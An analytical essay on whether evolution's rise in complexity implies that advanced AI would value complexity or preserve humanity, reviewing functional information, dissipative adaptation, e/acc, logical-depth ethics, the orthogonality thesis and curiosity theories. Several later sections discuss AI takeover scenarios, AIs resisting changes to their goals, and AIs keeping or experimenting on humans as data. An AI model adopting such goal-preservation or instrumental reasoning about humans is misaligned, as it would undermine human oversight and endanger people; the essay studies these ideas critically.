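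If the range of possibilities stays the same, a higher standard of performance can't be easier to meet than a lower one, so functional information can't fall as performance improves. The law is then close to the claim that selection for something produces more of it, which is usually true but compatible with organisms becoming simpler. Wong and colleagues accept that selection for rapid copying can shorten a genome and remove some of its functions while functional information for the selected function increases. So gene loss in parasites doesn't refute the law, and for the same reason the law doesn't predict that organisms will gain new kinds of parts.

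Lynch (2025) is much harsher in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*. He says the proposal lacks usable definitions of function and information, and that there is no evidence that natural selection drives organisms toward complexity. Cells with nuclei have more elaborate ribosomes (the structures that build proteins) than bacteria, but they don't build proteins faster or more accurately. When a gene duplicates and each copy keeps only part of the original job, as in the fungal pump, Lynch thinks this happens because selection is too weak to prevent it. He thinks complexity has grown in only a few lineages, mainly because their populations were small, which gave chance more influence. Jerry Coyne, who writes *Why Evolution Is True*, agrees with most of this but objects that most multicellular organisms are more complex than their ancestors.

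Lynch somewhat overstates his opponents' claim, since their law applies only where there is selection for a function. But they do disagree about causes, and this matters for forecasts. Wong and colleagues think selection drives the growth of complexity, while Lynch thinks complexity grows where selection is inefficient. If Lynch is right, the cause of rising complexity in organisms has no obvious counterpart in AI, because developers test their systems and discard the ones that perform badly.

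Meredith Root-Bernstein objected that simple organisms remain extremely common. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) answered that they never expected everything to become complex, and that some systems, such as atoms and minerals, seem to have a limit on how complex they can get. They added that bacteria may look simple only because biologists consider each cell alone, when most live in groups that share nutrients and divide up tasks. The first part of this answer is fair, but the argument about bacteria concerns the complexity of communities, so it can't show that bacterial lineages themselves tend to become more complex.

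A more serious problem is that the law is hard to test. Calculating functional information requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs. That is feasible for short strands of RNA, but a protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Sara Walker, who helped develop a rival measure called assembly theory, told Quanta Magazine that she sees no objective way to test the law. Robert Hazen, who helped propose the law, concedes that nobody can calculate the figure even for a single cell. He compares this to the asteroid belt, whose exact motions cannot be calculated either, though engineers can still steer spacecraft through it. This comparison makes the law look more testable than it is, because astronomers can measure where asteroids are and check an approximate forecast against what happens, whereas nobody has said what observation would show that an estimate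 of a cell's functional information was wrong.

Wong and colleagues suggest looking for evidence on Saturn's moon Titan, where sunlight steadily breaks up methane in the atmosphere and releases hydrogen. They propose that chemistry on the surface may have favoured graphene, a form of carbon that holds hydrogen and could help to rebuild the methane. NASA's planned *Dragonfly* mission could search for the relevant compounds. But graphene might form without any selection for storing hydrogen, and failing to find it would hardly count against the law because the proposal is speculative.

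The idea has spread regardless. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* (2026) lists it among the principles of biology and compares it to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy, or disorder, of an isolated system does not decrease. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* (2025) applies it to changes inside the body, but warns that the word "function" may mislead there. A tumour that persists performs a function in this sense, even if it harms the patient.

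AI fits the formula unusually well. A neural network's behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, few settings of which work well, and training searches for better ones. As training succeeds, functional information for the trained task rises. The law does not specify which task that will be. If machines replaced a forest with paper clip factories, functional information for making paper clips could rise as the forest disappeared.

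Hazen thinks that a system whose parts can reason and run experiments "in their heads" has even more room for open-ended growth, and that technology takes us "way beyond Darwinism". This is a claim about what will happen, and Wong and colleagues expressly deny having claimed that more functional information has "any objective moral value". Stuart Kauffman, a complexity theorist who welcomes their work, argues that nobody can list in advance the functions that evolution will invent. If he is right, even a true law of rising function would be little help in predicting what an advanced AI will do.

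### What England derived

The other proposal comes from the physicist Jeremy England. The laws governing molecules allow any process to run backwards, but a process that gives off heat is less likely to do so. For a particular path that the molecules might take,

probability of the path / probability of its reverse = *e*^(*Q*/*kT*),

where *Q* is the heat released to the surroundings, *T* is their temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If *Q* is 10*kT*, the path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

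England used this relation in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012) to derive the least heat that something must give off when it copies itself. This minimum depends on the replicator's size, growth rate, internal entropy and durability. The result doesn't imply that replicators will appear, and *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III* (2016) disputes its use for living cells. Applying the bound requires the probability that a cell division will run exactly backwards, with every molecular event undone. Nobody can observe such a reversal, and a cell's death is no substitute because a dying cell doesn't retrace the steps of its birth.

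Dissipative adaptation, an idea that England and his colleagues set out in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), later inspired forecasts about AI. They argue that when an outside source keeps supplying matter with energy, as sunlight does for a pond, the matter should tend to pass through organised states that are exceptionally reliable at absorbing that energy and dissipating it as heat. They expect this to happen even if nothing in the system can copy itself.

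A simple case shows what the mathematics does and doesn't deliver. Suppose a system can end up in state A or state B, which have equal energy, and every path to a given state absorbs the same amount of work, *W*. Then

*P*(A) / *P*(B) = [*R*(A) / *R*(B)] × *e*^((*W*_A − *W*_B)/*kT*).

Here *P* is the probability of reaching a state from the starting point, and *R* is the probability of returning from that state to the starting point, which is low when the route between the two is difficult. If reaching A absorbs 10*kT* more work than reaching B, the exponential term favours A by 22,000 to 1. But if returning from A is a million times less likely than returning from B, the system is still about 45 times as likely to end up in B as in A.

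So absorbing more energy makes a path more likely if other things are equal, but in chemistry they rarely are. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) likewise explains that a path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reversal, but not necessarily more likely than a different path from the same start. Finding the most likely path requires calculating *R*, and for anything like a cell that means working out the chemistry in detail.

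England cautioned in 2015 that a system with a history of absorbing energy may lose the ability to do so, as when a goblet vibrates in tune with a sound until it shatters. But in a simulation of a toy chemistry that he published with Tal Kachman and Jeremy Owen in 2017, particles under a rhythmic force formed structures that resonated with it, and the extra work they absorbed helped to stabilise them. Dissipative adaptation is therefore a real effect in some systems, but not a law that matter everywhere becomes more lifelike.

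Newer work makes broader claims. *Evolution expresses the second law of thermodynamics in action* (2026) seeks a physical explanation for why matter forms active agents. *Beyond the Second Law* (2025) argues that Darwinian evolution tends to increase entropy production and that this can explain the apparent rise in complexity. Yet it also says that for every complex multicellular organism, a dozen species have become simpler in order to live off it. Producing more entropy also doesn't require having more parts, since a fast-growing bacterium gives off far more heat per gram than an elephant.

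Attempts to put organisms and machines on one scale face the same difficulty. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson ranks things by how much energy flows through each gram of them per second. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, he argues that human society and its machines belong on the same scale as stars and animals, and that some inventions may be more complex than their inventors. But a resting person uses about 1.4 watts per kilogram, and a one-kilogram electric kettle uses about 2,000. The kettle therefore ranks more than a thousand times higher than the person, so the scale must be measuring something other than complexity. *Evolutionary Perspectives on Human-Artificial Intelligence Convergence* (2024) likewise suggests that one law based on energy gradients governs the universe, life, technology and human thought. Its examples, such as growing networks of scientific co-authors,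 show that several things have become more elaborate, but this is weak evidence that they did so for the same reason.

### Evolution with a destination

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of human and machine intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. Evolution, he writes, moves toward "greater complexity, greater elegance, greater knowledge, greater intelligence, greater beauty, greater creativity", and toward love. He compares its direction to the traditional idea of God.

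Kurzweil therefore claims that complexity will rise and that this is good. He says less about whether AI will want complexity to rise. He expects people to merge with their machines, so that the machines' values will be ours. That is a forecast about how people will use technology, and it doesn't follow from any trend in evolution. Complexity is also secondary in his own theory. He says evolution increases order, meaning information that fits a purpose, and a simpler design sometimes has more of it. His main evidence for acceleration is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, that get closer together over time. The chart has the same weakness as Stebbins's list, because anyone who chooses the steps that led to us, and remembers recent ones best, will find that history speeds up as it approaches us.

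In *The Goodness of the Universe*, the futurist John Smart (2021) argues that networks grow more ethical and empathic as they grow more complex. He thinks that machine-based life is inevitable on Earthlike planets, and that it will be "more ethical, empathic, and more self-constrained than biological life could ever be". Even if he is right that rising complexity will make machines more ethical, those machines need not want complexity for its own sake.

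Smart argues by analogy with the growth of an organism. Adults are more predictable than children, and development fails less often in an adult than in an embryo, so he expects civilisations to become more stable and restrained as they mature. He also cites Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, who argue that people have come under growing constraints against doing harm. One reader objected that the stability of adults might reflect survivorship bias, because embryos with serious defects die early. Smart replied that he thinks adults are more stable mainly because mature bodies have better networks for regulating themselves.

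Even if Smart is right about bodies, his analogy may not hold for civilisation. An embryo develops predictably because, over millions of generations, selection removed those that failed to. Human civilisation has no comparable line of ancestors. Smart suggests that the universe itself may reproduce and evolve, but that is far more speculative than the conclusion it is meant to support. He acknowledges that "there is little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs."

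### The will of the universe

Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, want technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as "Beff Jezos", and an anonymous co-author published one of the movement's founding documents, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in 2022. It cites Jeremy England's work and concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it to entropy. On this view, the tendency produced life, intelligence and capitalism. Supporters aim to follow the "will of the universe" by helping this tendency along.

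The notes claim that intelligence and civilisation will grow, and that people should speed this up. They don't really claim that AI will want complexity. Their nearest claim is that unconscious "zombie" intelligences, being at a thermodynamic disadvantage, will lose out to conscious ones. England's formulas contain nothing about consciousness, so they don't support this prediction. The notes also give no reassurance about the future of living things, since e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

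The notes also give no reason why people should do what the universe favours. A commenter imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nutrient cycle, but that is no reason to let her die. And if physics favoured the growth of civilisation as strongly as the notes say, it is unclear why that growth would need a movement to help it.

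Black holes pose a problem for the physical argument, because they produce entropy on a scale that no civilisation could match. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass, so when two equal black holes merge, their total entropy nearly doubles. Suppose a civilisation captured all the light of the Milky Way's stars, about 10³⁷ watts, and released it as heat at the temperature of deep space. It would need nearly 200 billion years to produce as much entropy as one merger of two black holes, each three times as massive as the Sun. If it prevented one such merger to protect an inhabited planet, it would prevent more entropy than it could have produced over the age of the universe. So if the will of the universe were to increase entropy above all, saving the planet would go against it, and matter falling into black holes would serve it better.

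An accelerationist could reply that most matter can't easily reach a black hole, and that life may be the best available way to produce entropy. That is reasonable, but it makes the outcome depend on the local options again. Lifeless Mercury turns more sunlight into heat than Earth does. England's argument also concerns systems that draw energy from outside, and as far as anyone knows, the universe has no outside source of energy.

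### Growth by merger

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that life becomes more complex mainly through mergers, as when a bacterium moved into another cell and became the mitochondrion. In his view, a merged organism needs what its parts need plus some way of coordinating them, so repeated mergers push evolution toward greater complexity in a way that small mutations alone would not.

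Agüera y Arcas bases part of his case on an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 2024. They filled a computer with random programs, each 64 bytes long. They repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result, which could rewrite itself, and separated the halves. They didn't reward programs for any behavior. Even so, programs that copied themselves often emerged and took over, including in runs without added random mutations. Agüera y Arcas interprets this as a series of mergers in which fragments that copied a little combined into programs that copied everything. The experiment is good evidence that replication can arise easily from interacting code. It is weaker evidence about what happens over the long run, because a replicator is only the first step towards a complex organism.

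He regards AI as the next such merger, in which people and machines come to depend on one another and form a larger intelligence, so he expects complexity to rise. He is also broadly optimistic about the result and doubts that humans and AI must be rivals. His argument doesn't require AI to want complexity, since neither partner in the ancient merger of cells wanted anything.

Of these forecasts, this one has the firmest basis in biology, because mergers certainly happened and had enormous consequences. But a list of mergers leaves out the lineages that lost a level of organization, and Marcot and McShea found no strong bias towards gains when they counted both gains and losses. A merger can also simplify the smaller partner, as it did the mitochondrion, which has kept very few of its ancestor's genes. If humans and AI do form a more complex whole, humans could still become simpler as parts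 of it.

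## The case that any intelligent agent would come to value complexity

People who forecast a universal rise in complexity give almost no reason why an AI would want it to continue, but other writers offer reasons. Some think complexity is good in itself and that a sufficiently capable mind would recognise this. Others think complexity is useful because any mind that learns needs something to learn from, and human civilisation is an unusually rich source.

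A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants only as a means to something else. An AI that valued living things only instrumentally would have no reason to preserve them once it found a better means to the same end.

### Complexity as computing time

In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye propose an ethics for any being that can value things, including robots, software and extraterrestrials. They observe that people try to protect living creatures, symphonies, books and scientific theories, all of which they think have a rich structure that took a long time to build. They call this organised complexity and look for a way to measure it that doesn't depend on human tastes.

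One candidate measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. But random strings score highest on this measure, because they have no pattern that would allow a shorter program. An ethics that maximised Kolmogorov complexity would rank static above a symphony, so Vidal and Delahaye reject the measure. They also reject Chaisson's measure, energy flow per gram, because it gives a painting a score of zero.

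They choose logical depth, the time a string's shortest program takes to produce it, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in 1988. Here are rough figures for three strings of a million digits:

| String | Shortest program | Time to run it |
|---|---|---|
| The digit 7, repeated | A few dozen characters | About a million steps |
| Random digits | About as long as the string | About a million steps |
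| The digits of π | Probably a few hundred characters | Perhaps a trillion steps |

A program for the repeated digit prints 7 over and over. A program for random digits has to contain them all and only copies them out. A program for π has to calculate its digits, and one simple method adds up about 700,000 terms of a series, each worked out to a million digits. The digits of π therefore look as disorderly as random ones but are far deeper.

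Bennett's full definition also considers programs slightly longer than the shortest, as Zenil (2018) explains in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*. Otherwise, a simple string could look deep because its shortest program was one character shorter than another but a billion times slower.

Bennett showed that deep objects can't arise quickly from shallow ones, so depth is evidence of a long history. Vidal and Delahaye consider deep objects valuable because they would be hard to rebuild. They derive three imperatives: to preserve organised complexity, to increase it, and to support whatever preserves and increases it. A composer who writes a new piece increases organised complexity. Recording the piece helps to preserve it, founding a music library helps to preserve many recordings, and supporting a government that funds libraries helps more indirectly.

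Vidal and Delahaye present this as an ethics that any intelligent being could adopt, but they don't predict that AI will adopt it. That prediction would follow only if complexity were good, a capable mind discovered that it was, and the discovery changed what the mind wanted.

### What an ethics of depth would protect

By this standard, killing a person is wrong because it destroys a very deep structure. Killing an animal is wrong for the same reason, especially if its species is endangered, because nobody could recover that structure after an extinction.

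The protection is weaker for anything that has near copies. Two identical books together have almost the same logical depth as one, so destroying one reduces the total only slightly. People are not copies of one another, but they share most of their anatomy and much of their culture, so the eight-billionth person would add far less to the total than the first. Vidal and Delahaye describe other ways to combine individuals' depth, such as summing each person's depth separately or raising the lowest, which would protect individuals better, but don't choose one. They favour equal rights for all people, but mainly because equal rights suit democracy and help society work well, reasons that don't depend on logical depth.

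Logical depth is also a property of strings, so a perfect digital record of an animal is as deep as the animal. An AI that cared only about preserving depth could scan a forest and then cut it down. Vidal and Delahaye could answer that a living forest will go on producing new structure, as their other two imperatives require. But then living things are valuable because they produce structure, and machines might produce more of it. Zenil notes that humans may become irrelevant to such an ethics if something else can increase depth more efficiently.

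Zenil also finds that the ethics gives little guidance on everyday questions, such as whether to torture an animal or kill a neighbour, since either act might raise or lower the world's total depth. And it can reward waste. Vidal and Delahaye cite Bitcoin's transaction record as valuable because of its great depth, but Zenil points out that producing it uses a lot of electricity on calculations with no evident benefit.

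### "Our values are complex"

*Complexity based moral values*, a 2012 post by Dmytry on the discussion site LessWrong, suggested that people may already care about complexity without realising it. Most people would rather get their happiness from art than from a wire in the brain, and Dmytry thought the wire repels them because it is so simple. Many people are also more reluctant to eat animals that behave in more complex ways. Dmytry added that these values match whatever evolution had been maximising on the path to *Homo sapiens*, perhaps because brains and evolution both find solutions by small improvements.

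The claim about evolution is weak, since selection often favours simpler bodies. Dmytry conceded that evolution had mostly improved bacteria and that the human lineage was a special case. But a lineage chosen because it led to us is bound to show a rise in complexity, as with Stebbins's list.

The commenters mostly attacked the claim about human values. One replied that people want others to be happy for specific reasons, which happen not to be simple. Hardly anyone would be pleased to hear that a friend was happy because the greatest common divisor of the numbers of red and black cars on the road was prime. Dmytry answered that this calculation is trivial compared with the perception that goes into enjoying a painting. He was then asked whether he would take a pill that made his happiness depend on a far more complicated but arbitrary function, since the pill should be attractive if complexity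 is what matters.

Another commenter distinguished "our values are complex" from "we value complexity", a distinction that seems decisive. A person may love their children, music and justice, and a full description of those loves might be very complex, but complexity need not be one of the things they love. Commenters also noted that pursuing complexity literally would mean pursuing entropy, for instance by heating a person to the highest possible temperature. Logical depth avoids that result because hot gas has little of it, but it doesn't help with the pill, since a function can be logically deep and still pointless.

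### Knowing what is good and not caring

Even if complexity is good in itself, an AI might know this and be indifferent. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make as many paperclips as possible. It might estimate the logical depth of a rainforest better than any human could, and then clear the forest to build a paperclip factory.

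Bostrom allows for exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He finds support in David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate action without some desire, but he doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh them.

An AI would also usually have a reason not to change its final goal. If an AI that wants paperclips started to want complexity instead, there would be fewer paperclips, so the change would be a mistake by its present standard. Bostrom notes that this reason can fail when other agents care about what the AI wants. For example, if they would trade only with agents that valued complexity, an AI might come to value it in order to trade.

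*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) therefore separates a strong version of the thesis, in which nearly any goal is compatible with nearly any intelligence in every environment, from a weak version, in which each such pair is possible in at least some environment. Cases like the trading one count only against the strong version. They also don't support the idea that intelligence leads an agent to value complexity, because the same pressure could make an AI value paperclips.

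The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, so it doesn't establish how likely an AI is to value complexity. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström considers an AI that keeps revising its goal until it settles on one, an idea he credits to Stuart Armstrong. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the AI could settle on almost any goal. If there is a single true morality that every superintelligence ends up following, it could settle on only one. There may also be a limited number of stable goals. Valuing complexity could be one of them, but so could many other goals, and we would need a specific reason to expect an AI to settle on complexity.

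### The moral realist's answer

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If people can know such truths, a superintelligence would presumably know them too. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. Realists who accept this view can then argue that a superintelligence would be motivated to act well.

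In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung takes this argument seriously because many philosophers accept its premises. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. From these figures alone, the share who hold both views could be anywhere from 7% to 41%, and Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

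Dung replies that even if internalism is true, an AI could discuss ethics expertly without being motivated to behave well. Internalists have long had to explain people like this, who may include some psychopaths. Strong internalists say that such people don't make genuine moral judgements, because they use words like "ought" without fully meaning them. The same description would apply to an AI that wrote excellent ethics papers and then turned everyone into paperclips.

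A realist could object that the AI would then lack a full grasp of moral truth, and that a superintelligence should lack nothing. Bostrom anticipates this and replies that grasping moral truth might require a faculty that an agent can lack while still being excellent at prediction and planning, the skills that would make it powerful. This seems to answer the claim that a superintelligence must be moral, but it leaves open whether the methods people use to build capable AI also tend to produce the missing faculty.

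The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if humans can ask whether their goals make sense, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips should be able to ask the same about that goal. Dung agrees that it could, but doubts that it would have a motive to act on the answer.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, the AI systems that learn to predict text. No agent can examine every option. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, and life offers far more choices than chess. An intelligent agent must therefore ignore nearly all of its options, and Heylighen thinks its values determine which ones it ignores. Because language models absorb knowledge and values together from human writing, he expects that a model asked to design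 a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material.

But a chess program also ignores nearly all sequences of moves, by estimating which positions tend to win. Any goal can supply such a filter, so the need for one doesn't favour complexity or kindness over paperclips. If Heylighen is right about language models, their good values come from the people who wrote the text they were trained on. That would be reassuring about AI trained in this way, but it would not show that intelligence by itself leads to any particular value.

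Even if moral realists are entirely right, it doesn't follow that complexity is good. The true morality might concern only happiness, or rights, or something nobody has thought of, and it might not favour humans. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* describes AIs that people have designed to be friendly, but that later discover some cosmic purpose in which humans don't matter. In that case, an AI that could not revise its values would have been safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that philosophers still dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on moral insights, and that an AI that reached them might not act on them.

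### A scarce source of data

Hume didn't deny that knowledge can change what we want as a means to something else. A reader of the Oxford essay gives the example of someone who wants a glass of gin but no longer wants to drink it after learning that it contains petrol. An AI that didn't value complexity in itself might likewise want to preserve it after learning that it was useful.

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that almost any AI would have a reason to preserve complexity. Learning means finding patterns that compress data into a shorter description. A better description of the world helps with almost any goal, so almost any AI will want more data with patterns to find. Simulations don't provide this, according to the essay, because an AI that runs one only works out the consequences of what it already knows. Stars and gas planets are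 too simple for an AI to learn much from them. Human civilisation is the richest known source of complexity outside a simulation, and destroying it would destroy training data. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might have to compete with an AI that wanted only screwdrivers, and some pattern in human history might help it win.

According to the essay, an AI would leave people alone as far as possible because interference would contaminate the data, much as people sterilise Mars probes and protect isolated islanders from contact.

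An AI can learn a lot from a simulation even if it already knows the rules. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess, became stronger than the best existing chess program after a few hours of playing against itself. Everything it learned followed from the rules, but nobody could have learned it just by reading them. Similarly, a short program determines all the digits of π, yet they take a long time to compute. However, an AI can't discover by self-play that the rules of chess have changed, or learn facts about the world that its simulation leaves out.

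*AI Needs Us?*, another LessWrong essay, argues that humans are too complex to simulate, because no model is as detailed as the thing it represents and small errors grow. It cites a calculation that predicting a ninth collision between billiard balls requires allowing for the gravity of a person standing beside the table. Human society might be similarly unpredictable, so the only way to find out what it will do would be to let it continue. The essay adds that a simulation detailed enough to work might contain conscious beings, and that switching it off would be like killing them. But that would deter only an AI that already cared about conscious beings, and people fear that an AI might not.

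A commenter objected that the argument proves too much. The only way to learn more digits of π is to compute them, so an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would need ever larger computers, and might build them from the atoms in human bodies. The author replied that such an AI would prefer to study more complex things than π. But that reply assumes the AI prefers complexity, which is what the argument was supposed to explain.

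### What a curious agent finds interesting

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since the early 1990s on a theory that makes curiosity precise. In his account, an agent keeps a compressed record of what it has observed and earns a reward whenever it finds a way to compress the record further:

curiosity reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning.

Suppose an agent sees the first million digits of π without knowing where they come from. It needs about 415 kilobytes to store them, as it would for random digits. If it discovers the rule that generates them, it needs only a few hundred bytes and gets a very large reward. The digits bring no further reward after that, although they are as deep as before. Random digits never bring any reward, because they have no pattern to find.

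A curious agent of this kind therefore values whatever it can still learn from quickly enough to justify the effort, rather than complexity as such. This is a problem for the claim that AI would keep humans because nobody can compress them. If human behaviour had no shorter description, the agent would find it as boring as static. If it does have one, the agent will eventually find most of it and lose interest. Humans would hold its interest for as long as they kept producing new patterns it could learn, which might be a very long time or a short one.

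When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he said that the safest AI would be maximally curious, because it would find humanity much more interesting than the absence of humanity. This is a proposal about what to build, unlike the claim that any AI would want human data. It would work only if developers could give an AI lasting curiosity and humans satisfied that curiosity better than anything else did.

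### Learning without a love of novelty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. They doubt that it would be curious in the human sense. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the book's online supplement, they accept that any capable agent has to investigate things it doesn't understand, but argue that it needn't enjoy doing so. It can estimate how much a piece of information would help and seek it when the benefit outweighs the effort and resources required.

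For example, an AI might have to choose between two sites for a paperclip factory. The first would certainly yield 100 tonnes. The second is equally likely to yield 160 tonnes or nothing, for an average of 80. Without more information, the AI should choose the first site and get 100. If a survey could reveal what the second site would yield, the AI would get 160 half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 130. The survey is therefore worth up to 30 tonnes of paperclips, even to an AI that doesn't value surveys for their own sake. A second survey of the same site would be worth nothing, because the AI would already know the yield.

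People often investigate things without estimating what they will gain, and sometimes they find something valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could notice how often such investigation has been useful and set aside time for it, without any love of discovery. They make the same case about variety. An AI that wanted the tastiest cheesecake and controlled a billion galaxies might use up one galaxy trying different recipes. It would then fill the rest with cheesecake made from the best recipe and never feel bored.

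This is a convincing reply to the claim that every intelligent agent must love novelty, but it doesn't show that no AI will. Humans probably evolved curiosity because it was useful and then came to value it for its own sake, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that something similar could happen in language models. They suggest that an AI with a basic drive to explore might replace it with a more efficient calculation. But by their own reasoning, an AI that valued exploration for its own sake would resist that change, just as an AI that wanted titanium cubes would refuse to start wanting happiness.

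### How many people, and on what terms

Even if an AI wanted interesting things around it, it would have reason to keep humans on these grounds only if they were more interesting than whatever else it could make with the same resources. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that other arrangements of matter would inevitably be better. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* reasons that something designed to be interesting should be more interesting than something that merely happens to exist, such as a rock or a human being.

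The claim that any intelligent agent would inevitably come to value complexity is too strong. An AI that wanted to know how life and minds actually arose could not replace Earth with something it had invented, because Earth is the only known example. Earth also receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest might give up very little by sparing it. But the AI would still need a reason to spare Earth, and if it were interested in history, it might be satisfied with records. Yudkowsky and Soares mention preserved brains, or a file that lists where our atoms used to be.

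An AI that wanted living people would not necessarily want eight billion of them. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate how common an opinion or habit is to within about one percentage point. A sample that small would miss many rare people, and *AI Needs Us?* stresses that outliers can change history. But a sample of three million, about one in 2,700 of the people now alive, has a 95% chance of including at least one person with a trait that occurs in one person in a million. A civilisation can't function normally with so few people, so an AI that wanted to study large societies would have to keep more, though it still wouldn't need any particular person.

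An AI that valued complexity would not necessarily leave people free. A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* asks why happy people living undisturbed should be the best source of novelty, when an AI could force people to be creative or breed a more compliant species. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* answers that interference contaminates the data. That is true for some questions, and someone who wants to know how wild chimpanzees live should stay out of their way. But scientists who want to know what causes a disease give it to laboratory mice, and an AI that wanted to know how societies collapse might learn more by causing a collapse than by waiting for one. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* imagines thousands of planets with real people living under artificial skies.

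Heylighen gives people a better role, as partners in research. He argues that AI has already absorbed most of what humans have written, and that new knowledge has to come from acting in the world, which humans, AI and instruments do best together. If so, an AI that wanted to learn would need people who were healthy, educated and free to follow their own ideas. But it would need them only as long as they added something that robots and automated laboratories couldn't supply with fewer resources. Heylighen thinks no independent AI could manage alone, however powerful its computers, but he shows only that an AI needs contact with the world, not that the contact must be through humans.

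Even an AI indifferent to humanity also has some reason not to destroy it hastily, because it could not undo the destruction or be sure in advance that people had nothing left to teach it. Economists have long recognised that waiting has a value of its own when a choice is irreversible and more information may arrive. But this is only a reason to keep the option of studying humans, and an AI might keep most of that option by storing frozen embryos, genomes and a copy of every library.

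## Whether a trend in evolution predicts what agents want

Writers who pass from the history of life to the values of AI rarely spell out the steps in between. An argument that connects the two could run as follows:

1. The maximum complexity of life has risen.
2. It rose because most lineages have a bias towards greater complexity.
3. A process with such a bias tends to produce agents that value complexity.
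4. The process that produces advanced AI has the same bias.
5. Therefore, advanced AI will probably value complexity.

The conclusion follows well enough if the four premises are true, and the first one is true. Biologists have tested the second with mixed results. Crustacean limbs support it, while trilobites and mammal backbones count against a steady push. But the step from a biased process to agents that value complexity is a claim about what agents want, and limb counts don't show what an animal wanted. A biological result could support that step only indirectly, if whatever made complexity rise also led agents to want it.

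### What there is to inherit

If complexity rose passively, evolution had no drive towards it that AI could inherit. The most complex lineage at any time may differ from the others only by chance, in which case its descendants have no special tendency towards complexity, and neither do any machines they build.

If selection drove the rise, complexity was useful to particular organisms in particular settings. Snowflake yeast, for example, gained or lost its clusters depending on which form the experimenters favoured. Selection can also improve an organism's body without making the organism value the improvement. A lobster may leave more young because it has pincers, paddles and walking legs, whether or not it likes having several kinds of limb.

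Selection can produce a preference for complexity if individuals with that preference leave more offspring. This may have happened in some songbirds. Clive Catchpole reported in 1980 that male sedge warblers with larger song repertoires found mates sooner, which suggests that females prefer varied songs. But a preference for varied songs gives a female no reason to care about complexity elsewhere, such as the number of beetle species in her habitat.

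If complexity rises without selection, as it may have done in the fungal pump, preferences don't cause the increase. Even if we proved that all lineages tend to gain complexity this way, we could not infer from that what any organism wants.

A general law, such as the proposed law of increasing functional information, would describe what happens when agents act, whatever they want. The second law of thermodynamics already works this way. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, which raises the entropy of the surroundings. This happens whether the person is selfish or generous, and hardly anyone wants to raise entropy. The more general a law is, the less we can infer from it about any agent's goals, because it holds for agents with opposite goals.

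### Sugar, sex and company

Even when selection does shape what animals want, they rarely end up wanting the thing it favoured. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, selection can only make some inherited tendencies more common than others. It can't adjust an individual's behaviour to its situation, so the individual acts on those tendencies even where they no longer help.

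Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with taste buds in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Human taste evolved among people who often came close to starving and ate foods like apples and roast rabbit. Liking sugar helped them get enough energy. Chocolate didn't exist, so there was no selection for resisting it. LessWrong's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds adjusted to promote reproductive success, someone with plenty of calories but too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

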